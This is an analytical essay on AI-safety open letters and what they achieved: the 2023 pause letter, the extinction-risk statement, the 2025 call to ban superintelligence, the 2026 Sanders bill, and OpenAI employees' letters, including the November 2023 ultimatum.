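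Almost none of these people had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone on the list expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that on average its sentiment matched his own.

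They all believed that companies were moving too fast, but they hoped to reach different audiences. Some were thinking of the developers. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted regulators to act. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many simply wanted the public to pay attention.

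Most did not share the letter's fears of catastrophe either. They talked about convincing falsehoods, fraud, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and engineers who released products they did not understand. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), pointed out that a civil engineer would not just build a new kind of bridge and let the public try it. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who thought systems beyond GPT-4 were too dangerous to build at all. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was enough reason to stop.

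The sample is small and leans towards MIT and people the institute had approached personally, so it may not represent the thousands who signed later. But the students collected these answers in April and May 2023, when the six months had barely begun, so the signers were not making excuses for a failure.

Albergotti's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023) is an interview with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, published that September. Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing one. On 31 March, however, the institute had written that its "central hope" was for the companies racing to develop AI to pause and coordinate. Tegmark could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but the aim he described in September was much easier to achieve.

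People signed the letter for different reasons, which made their signatures hard to interpret. The list of signatories made it common knowledge that many experts were uneasy, but an executive could reasonably doubt that most of them would be angry if training continued.

### What the companies did

At an MIT event on 13 April, Altman agreed with parts of the letter but said it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Business Insider reported. An early version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman denied this and said OpenAI would not start for some time. On 16 May he told a Senate hearing that it had no plans to start within six months, and in June he said "We are nowhere close to it", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

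By 13 November, three days before the end of the six months he had described to the senators, he had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5 and hoped to raise more money from Microsoft to support the effort (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023)). However, "working on" a model need not mean training it.

If Altman's statements were accurate, OpenAI did not train GPT-5 during the six months the signers had named, which ended in late September. The letter should not be credited with this. Altman gave other reasons, such as the need for new ideas, and told the MIT audience that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (AIwire (2023)). A long gap between generations was also normal for OpenAI, which had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 between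 training and release.

Outsiders also had no way to check whether OpenAI was training GPT-5. In February, Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded from chip sales figures that it was. Even if OpenAI had paused training, it had not done so in the public and verifiable way the signers had asked for.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept adding to GPT-4, including plugins that connected the model to the internet and to other companies' software. Altman said that such additions raised safety issues which the signers had "totally left out". This was a real gap, since a company could stay within the letter's threshold while giving an existing model new abilities and hundreds of millions of users.

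Other companies moved faster. Google was developing Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Meta and Amazon shifted money and staff into AI. Six months after the letter, Gizmodo (2023) concluded that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun". The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, agreed, writing in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that the race had "if anything" intensified.

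Companies were responding to the success of ChatGPT and would probably have invested just as heavily without the letter, so it does not follow that the letter sped them up. Reiner believed they had slowed down a little, but admitted it was impossible to know.

### Musk as signer and founder

Musk's signature attracted the most suspicion. A Nevada state filing showed that he had founded an AI company, X.AI, on 9 March, 13 days before the letter's date. Reporters found the filing in mid-April (ABS-CBN's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, 2023). Musk had also bought thousands of costly processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned (Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company*).

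Musk co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that his foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor.

Critics could therefore argue that the pause would serve OpenAI's rivals. If a new company is 18 months behind the leader and the leader stops for six months, the gap shrinks to 12 months, because the newcomer is still below the threshold and can keep working. Every company behind OpenAI would have gained, whatever its owner thought about safety.

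The organisers could reply that Musk did not write the letter, since the institute says the only signers involved in drafting it were the experts it consulted. A pause that included "all key actors" would also have bound him as soon as he caught up. Most of the academics who signed had no AI company to protect. And Musk may have been sincere, because someone can think a race is dangerous and still prefer competing to watching others win.

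Musk asked competitors to stop while he was preparing to start a company that would compete with them. This does not weaken the argument for a pause, but it made his signature weaker evidence that he believed in one. He broke no promise, but his support would have been more convincing if he had made a sacrifice for it, by offering to hold back his own company until the others had agreed on safety rules.

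### What changed in politics

Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023), including the two leading its work on the EU's AI Act, gave the letter its most detailed official answer. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023) reported it on 17 April. The lawmakers wrote that they shared some of the signers' concerns but disagreed with the "more alarmist statements", and they did not support a pause. They promised to add rules to the Act for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which products such as ChatGPT run, and asked the European Commission's president and President Biden to convene a summit.

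Much of this later happened. Britain, rather than the EU or the United States, hosted a summit that November, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety, and the Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024. The letter may have hastened these steps. But the Act was already under negotiation, and the lawmakers first said that the spread and rapid improvement of powerful AI had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", and only then mentioned the letter.

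Tegmark told Albergotti that Senate hearings were among the results of the letter. At the hearing on 16 May, Senator Josh Hawley gave a different explanation, saying that senators could not have held it a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

The letter came up near the end of the hearing, when Hawley asked the witnesses whether the signers were right. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who had signed, said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He would rather stop companies from releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review. Altman preferred audits and mandatory safety standards for models to what he called a "calendar-clock pause", and wondered what companies were supposed to do after the six months. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a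 pause was practical. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Cory Booker then spoke against the idea or dismissed it, and no senator endorsed it.

Opinion polls are even less help in isolating the letter's effect. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported that 80% of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. Tegmark cited another poll in which two thirds wanted some kind of pause. Both polls came after the letter, so they show that many people sympathised with it, but not that it persuaded anyone. Earlier polls would not settle the matter either, because ChatGPT had appeared only four months before the letter and GPT-4 two weeks before, and anyone who became worried that spring could have been reacting to any of them.

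The organisers' assessments became less optimistic over time. In September 2023 they listed a stronger European draft law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. In the same statement, Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) in *The Pause Letter* added to the list the AI Act, the British summit and Biden's executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government. He also wrote that the companies had sped up and that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside.

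The letter probably changed what people could respectably say about AI more than it changed what governments did. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to win a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. The lawmakers' reply and Hawley's question support that judgement, since both named or described the letter. Even without the letter, ChatGPT would very likely have led to hearings and new European rules. The letter's own contribution was to make officials say whether development should slow down, though most said no.

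### Hype, present harms, verification and China

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, was the first source listed in the letter's footnotes. One of the paper's main points was that claiming human-like intelligence for these models is itself harmful. Timnit Gebru, a co-author, complained that the letter's organisers "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper", ForkLog reported.

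Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objecting to phrases such as "powerful digital minds". They thought such language advertised the products, led people to trust a chatbot's answers too easily, and shifted responsibility from the companies to the machines.

The institute replied that AI systems already matched people at many tasks, and that their power was growing whatever anyone called it. Later events support the organisers on this point, because companies have since built systems far more capable than GPT-4. But the critics' worry about advertising applies even if the claims were true, because an accurate warning that a product may soon outthink its makers can also attract investors.

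Gebru and colleagues also objected that the signers had left out the exploitation of workers, the mass theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, told Reuters that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

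The organisers answered that people could work on present and future harms together, and that the institute had supported laws against both. The two sides' positions overlapped, since the signers had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and the critics approved of their proposal for watermarks on synthetic media. At the Senate hearing, senators asked mostly about elections, copyright, privacy, children and jobs, and Marcus remarked late in the session that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". One hearing cannot show how attention shifted elsewhere, but this one is some evidence against the fear that the letter would distract legislators.

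The organisers asked for a verifiable pause without explaining who would verify it or how, and Mitchell pointed out that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in a training run. But OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4, so other companies could not tell exactly where the limit was. And if Altman was right that models would now improve in ways other than getting bigger, a company could build a more powerful system while staying under the limit.

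Tegmark later gave Albergotti a partial answer. Few companies make the necessary chips, he said, and the data centres that hold them use so much power that they are visible from space. Governments could require chip makers to know who their large customers are. This might well detect the largest training runs, but governments would have to set up the scheme first, and the signers wanted the pause to begin immediately.

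Blumenthal raised the objection about China, though he spoke of "adversaries". He told the hearing that the world would not wait and that a "flat stop sign" would mean sticking America's head in the sand. The institute had already replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Tegmark added that China had restrained its technology companies more than the United States had restrained its own, because the Communist Party feared losing control to them. Aguirre saw China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow the release of AI when they want to.

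The reply about catching up works for a six-month pause, but the signers had asked for at least six months. They also wanted protocols that would make systems safe beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody knew how to write them. If the companies had taken that standard seriously, the pause could have lasted for years, and China's position would have mattered much more. Altman raised the same problem when he asked what would happen after six months.

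Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had a commercial interest in continued AI development, but he also knew many of the people to whom the letter was addressed.

### Why the companies kept going

Booker told the hearing that "nobody's pausing" because no enforcement body existed to make them, and Marcus agreed. The signers had asked governments to step in if companies refused, but no American agency had the power to forbid a training run. Congress would have had to create that power, and senators were still debating whether AI needed an agency.

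The lack of enforcement cannot be the whole explanation, however. The institute cited the pause in recombinant DNA research as a precedent, and biologists had kept to that pause without enforcement. But the biologists had little to lose from a delay of some months, whereas AI companies in 2023 stood to lose customers and investors.

The companies would also all have had to agree to pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies did not want to destroy the world but did not trust each other to stop. The difficulty grows with the number of competitors. If five companies can train models more powerful than GPT-4, and each has a 90% chance of keeping to a pause independently of the others, a company that stops has only a 66% chance that all four rivals will stop too. If each has a 70% chance, that figure falls to 24%. Inspections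 could raise these odds, so the vagueness about verification was especially damaging.

The institute believed that the companies wanted to pause and that only competition prevented them. Altman's testimony counts against this, at least for OpenAI. He told the senators that he saw no reason not to train a new model, and he did not make this depend on what rivals were doing. He also said that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. OpenAI could have publicly promised not to, on condition that Google and others made the same promise, and it would have given up very little in the short run. Distrust of rivals does not fully explain why Altman never made this offer. He may have feared that a first pause would lead to a second.

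Perilli had suspected as much when he asked whether people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build a machine as capable as a human would "let a group of researchers or AI ethicists get in the way". Better trust between companies would not be enough to restrain executives who think this way.

The letter's remaining weakness was that few of its signers had authority inside the leading AI companies, though the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives among them. The number of objecting employees in the employer's inequality was therefore close to zero. The signers could threaten only the companies' reputation, while the value of the disputed work included the whole market for the next generation of AI. Customers were also adopting the technology faster than ever.

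Most signers of the pause letter were not training such models, so they had no work to withhold, unlike the biologists of 1974 or Google's employees in 2018. This was probably the demand's most basic flaw, since senior people at several companies could have vouched for their employers and made trust less of a problem. Staff of AI companies did sign a statement on pacing in July 2026.

In May 2023, Altman and many other leading figures who had not signed the pause letter endorsed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. The statement included no request for companies to stop training.

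## The extinction-risk statement of 2023 and the superintelligence statement of 2025

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released the one-sentence extinction-risk statement on 30 May 2023. Its request was modest enough that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. The Future of Life Institute went much further in October 2025, publishing a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It drew far more signatures, but the names the institute publicised did not include the head of any leading AI company.

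### One sentence and no demand

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The 22-word sentence does not call for a law, a pause or a safety test, and it does not specify who should act.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, kept the statement short so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could all sign it. He told the New York Times that the centre had avoided proposing some 30 different measures because a long list "dilutes the message" (Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

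A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that each of 30 proposals would be acceptable to 90% of the experts who share the general worry, and that objections to different proposals are unrelated. Only about 4% of those experts would accept all 30, compared with 59% for a list of five. In practice a long letter would lose fewer people, because objections overlap and some people sign texts they partly dislike, as many had done in March, but each added proposal would still give someone a reason to refuse.

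The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The sentence then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the forged names that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter.

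More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time of the release, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The list also includes professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the American congressman Ted Lieu and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), executives from Microsoft signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

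The centre wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in the field had admitted such fears only in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The statement achieved the centre's aim, since the people running three of the leading companies signed it, and after 30 May nobody could plausibly say that only outsiders worried about extinction.

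The organisers achieved this breadth by leaving out any obligation. An executive could sign and start training a larger model the next day without contradicting the text. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also set a low standard. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online forum discussion that began on launch day, one participant remarked that governments handle those two dangers badly, so equal treatment for AI would not be very reassuring. Another passed on the criticism that professors could sign and then carry on as before, because a warning about extinction "shields them from having to change anything in practice".

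Other critics suspected the companies of wanting regulation that would hurt smaller rivals. A Telegraph column quoted in the same discussion argued that large firms can afford to comply with heavy rules while new entrants cannot. Defenders replied that most of the signers were academics, who had no market to protect. This is a fair answer for the list as a whole, but not for the chief executives. Altman, among them, had already expressed support for government licences for the makers of the largest models.

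A week before the release, Altman and two colleagues had also proposed cooperation among the leading developers and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These proposals were much more specific than the sentence he then signed, which went no further than what he had already said publicly.

### How governments used the statement

The first official response came the next day. A reporter asked John Kirby, a spokesman for the US National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Kirby said "we're taking this extremely seriously", but the action he cited, a meeting with technology executives, predated the statement.

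Britain went further when its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced on 7 June that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. The UK Government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, said that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons could. The release did not name the extinction-risk statement, but the date and the comparison leave little doubt that this was the warning.

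Sunak announced the summit eight days after the statement, which probably gave him a public justification for work he had already begun. In May he had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street and discussed AI with the other G7 leaders, and his government had already launched a £100 million taskforce on AI safety. Hassabis and Amodei both praised the summit in the press release announcing it.

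Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole extinction-risk statement to the European Parliament on 13 September in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She then called for a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the one that reviews climate science for governments. She also urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act soon, which the Commission had proposed long before the statement. A few minutes later she announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. She evidently saw no conflict between taking the warning seriously and helping European companies catch up.

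Sunak quoted the sentence in full on 26 October, a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he described losing control of AI as the most unlikely and extreme of the dangers, and said it was not something people should be "losing sleep over right now". He argued that leaders nevertheless had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were giving the warning. This is the best evidence that the executives' signatures mattered, because a list made up only of professors would not have supported his argument.

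Sunak's proposals were much milder than the danger he described. He announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models, and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He said companies should not mark their own homework, but he also presented the government's access to their models as something they had granted out of trust, and so could presumably withdraw.

At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint text, published as the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether from deliberate misuse or from systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. It does not use the word "extinction" or refer to the statement. The statement plausibly influenced the declaration, since the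 host had quoted it a week earlier, but this is only an inference.

The same is true of the American position. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris spoke in London about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons that could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether it was not also "existential" for an older man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm (Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). Harris was clearly responding to the debate about extinction, but she did not mention the statement.

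She also described President Biden's executive order on sharing safety test results, which went further than anything Sunak had announced for companies, but she did not link the order to the statement. Sunak and von der Leyen, the two leaders who quoted the statement, did not propose any new binding rule because of it.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics had complained since the pause letter that warnings about the distant future drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Nature made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial, which urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The article *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial and quotes it alongside a similar piece in the Washington Post.

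*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk must first have some effect, such as more hype and investment or more prominence for technology executives, and that effect must then draw attention away from present harms. The first step is doubtful for investment, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The second is more plausible in some circumstances, such as when a warning is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not yet exist, and explicitly plays down current harms.

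The 2023 statement is abstract, and the centre said that it concerned advanced future systems. But it does not play down present harms, and in the press release the centre called it "crucial" to address those that people were already feeling. The statement itself does not mention present harms, however, and far more people will have read it than the press release.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance. They ran the first experiment on 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third on 4,800 Americans in June.

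Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its immediate harms, or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in content. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

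People who read about extinction were mostly no less worried about immediate harms than the control group, contrary to what the critics would expect. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the third study, participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

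In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third study, which was larger, found a small, insignificant increase. Because the second study's result did not recur, it is only weak evidence of distraction. Overall, the experiments found no consistent effect, but they did not rule one out.

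The survey participants also didn't have to choose between concerns. A person can worry more about both kinds of harm at once, but a parliament has limited sitting days and a ministry has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

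The official documents of 2023 only partly support these critics. The countries at Bletchley included bias, privacy and disinformation in their declaration, Harris used the word "existential" to draw attention to present harms, and Sunak wanted his institute to study everything from bias to the most extreme risks. But it is easy to mention a harm in a speech or declaration, and none of this shows how officials later divided their time and money.

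Sunak's speech suggests a different worry, which public surveys cannot test. Talk of extinction may let ministers appear to be acting on the gravest danger while they postpone laws of every kind. Sunak repeated an extremely serious warning, announced a programme of testing, and declined to rush into regulation, which meant no early rules for present harms either.

### What the signing companies did next

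Signing probably changed the companies' conduct very little. Google and OpenAI kept developing their next models, and Meta, whose leaders had not signed, was also investing more in AI. Signers and non-signers behaved alike on the most important question, which was whether to keep building more powerful systems.

The statement more plausibly helped to secure smaller concessions. By September 2023, according to von der Leyen, seven large technology companies had agreed to voluntary rules on safety and security in the United States. Harris said that these commitments ranged from reporting vulnerabilities in models to protecting the models from "bad actors". Companies had also given the British government what Sunak called "privileged access" to their models. An executive who had just called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority would have found it awkward to refuse such requests,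 so the statement may have helped officials to make them.

But officials had been talking to the same executives before the statement appeared, and the companies might have agreed to the commitments anyway in the hope of avoiding stricter laws. Harris called the commitments "an initial step" and said that without strong oversight some technology companies choose profit over the public's safety. None of the measures she described limited how large a model a company could train or how soon.

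Signing was therefore weak evidence of what the executives were prepared to give up, though it may still have honestly reflected what they believed. In September 2026, more than three years later, the Associated Press counted Altman and Amodei among the technology leaders at odds with President Trump over his resistance to greater government oversight (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Their persistence is evidence that they did not sign only for publicity, although they spent those years building the technology they were warning about.

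### The call for a ban in 2025

The Future of Life Institute released its superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025. The signers call for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

Unlike the pause letter, the statement has no time limit or technical threshold. It also doesn't specify who would impose the ban, who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how anyone would measure public support. In its press release, the institute set the bar at "most cognitive tasks", but the introduction to the statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".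 A system could pass the first test years before the second, so a ban would need to specify which applied.

This vagueness let people with different aims sign the same text. Stuart Russell, who signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. People who wanted superintelligence never to be built could also sign. The institute, which had organised the pause letter, now stressed that the signers wanted innovation through controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development" (Hardin, 2026, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

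More than 800 people had signed the 2025 statement at its launch (The Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025), and the Future of Life Institute's page for it later listed 71,390 signatures. Hinton and Bengio signed, as they had in 2023. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; the retired admiral Mike Mullen; an adviser to the Pope; evangelical leaders; and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety (*AI Safety Newsletter 65*).

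The institute's announced signatories do not include Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. Their absence is unsurprising, since many leading AI companies, according to the statement's introduction, have the stated goal of building superintelligence within a decade. A chief executive could warn of extinction without giving up that goal, but calling for a ban on superintelligence would mean giving it up, at least until the two conditions were met.

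The institute published a national poll of Americans at the same time. It found that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the existing state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support this, because the other 95% may include people who want regulated companies to race and people who had no opinion. The 64% figure matches the statement most closely and is a clear majority, but the campaign's own organisers released the poll.

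### The bill of September 2026

Less than a year later, on 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont suggested banning superintelligence (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently prohibit it, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

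The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until the department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. These provisions specify a means of enforcement, which the 2025 statement had left open. The bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent, whereas the signers had wanted one that could end when certain conditions were met.

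The evidence linking the statement to the bill is therefore circumstantial. The institute's campaign had made a ban on superintelligence a familiar proposal with supporters in both parties, and Sanders adopted the same target. But by September 2026 he had more recent reasons to act, including public warnings from people in the industry. The statement may have made the bill easier to propose without causing it. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

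### What a stronger demand costs

The 2025 statement called for a ban, which was more demanding than the 2023 statement about extinction, but it attracted many times more signatures. The totals are not directly comparable, because the Center for AI Safety had concentrated on experts and public figures in 2023, while the institute invited anyone to sign in 2025. Even so, the 2025 statement drew prominent supporters from a wider range of political and religious backgrounds.

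The 2025 statement's stronger demand lost it the support of the people who would have to obey it. A ban on superintelligence takes nothing from a prince, a pastor or a retired admiral, but it would end the central project of a leading AI company. As the demand gets stronger, AI executives have much more to lose by signing, while little changes for most other people, so a campaign first loses the signatures of those who could carry out its request themselves.

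Which statement works better depends on whom the organisers hope to persuade. Sunak could use the 2023 sentence because developers had signed it, so he could justify acting without having to trust outside critics. But it contained no policy proposals, which left the companies free to supply their own, as Altman had done a week before the release. The 2025 text is more useful to a legislator who already wants a ban, because two of its signatories, Bannon and Rice, can reassure voters who would never take advice from the same politician.

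Neither group of organisers made a demand between these extremes, such as asking each company to promise to disclose its largest training runs, or to stop if its rivals stopped. An executive could have accepted either without abandoning the business, and outsiders could have checked at least the first. The staff who drafted the July 2026 statement on pacing also had to weigh breadth of support against strength of commitment.

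Some employees went further than their chief executives had in 2023. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders bill, saying that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". A software engineer at Google DeepMind, Swante Scholz, also endorsed it, stressing that he was not speaking for his employer. Their public support for a law that would halt some of their own companies' most advanced work is better evidence of conviction than signing the 2023 statement, which required nothing of its signatories.

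## Letters by OpenAI staff, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's employees have used letters for different purposes. In November 2023, nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back by the end of the next day. Over the following two years, much smaller groups of current and former staff asked for the freedom to criticise AI companies, for laws to protect people who do, and for OpenAI's founding non-profit to keep control of the business.

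### The ultimatum of November 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The directors' duty was to the mission of developing AI safely, not to investors. On Friday 17 November four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They replaced him with Mira Murati, a senior executive, and then over the weekend with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

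On Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The Decoder (2023) first reported about 650 signatures and later 730. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said he deeply regretted it. The other three directors held out until late on Tuesday. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when Altman returned.

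The employees' threat to leave was credible partly because they had been offered other jobs. In a passage quoted by Gulf News, they wrote that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". The directors also could not safely discount the threat, because if even a third of the signers had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, nearly a third of its staff. By comparison, only about 6% of Google's workforce signed the Maven petition in 2018.

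Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy up to $1 billion of OpenAI stock, much of it from staff, at a valuation of $86 billion (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*). If employees had sold all of it in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. The investors had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. Employees who stayed at OpenAI without him would probably have lost the sale anyway, so leaving would cost them less than before.

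Employees who moved to Microsoft would also have lost the sale, so they had good reason to hope that nobody would test the threat. A former employee told Business Insider that it was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* repeated the remark. Others said they had felt pressure to sign, according to Wccftech. Once nearly everyone had signed, colleagues could easily work out who had not, and Altman might soon be in charge again. The last few hundred signatures are therefore poor evidence of what those people believed. But the directors could not find out how many were bluffing without risking the company.

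No other protest by AI workers has won so much so quickly. But the employees used their power to remove directors whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit. The newsletter Platformer concluded in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that most of them preferred to work at a conventional start-up, where their equity would be worth millions. This reading may be a little harsh. The directors had not publicly given safety as their reason for dismissing Altman, and an employee could value safety and still think they had handled the dismissal badly.

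AI development might not have slowed even if the directors had held out. They would have kept a company with few staff, while the people who had left built similar models at Microsoft, whose board answers to shareholders. As Belfield had argued of AI researchers generally, scarce skills gave OpenAI's employees great power over their employer, but such power favours restraint only when employees want it. Altman benefited from the letter again in 2026, when OpenAI's lawyers cited it during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*.

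### The exit agreements

The few employees who wanted to criticise OpenAI after leaving faced a financial penalty. Much of their pay was equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time. In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had made it possible for them to lose even vested equity.

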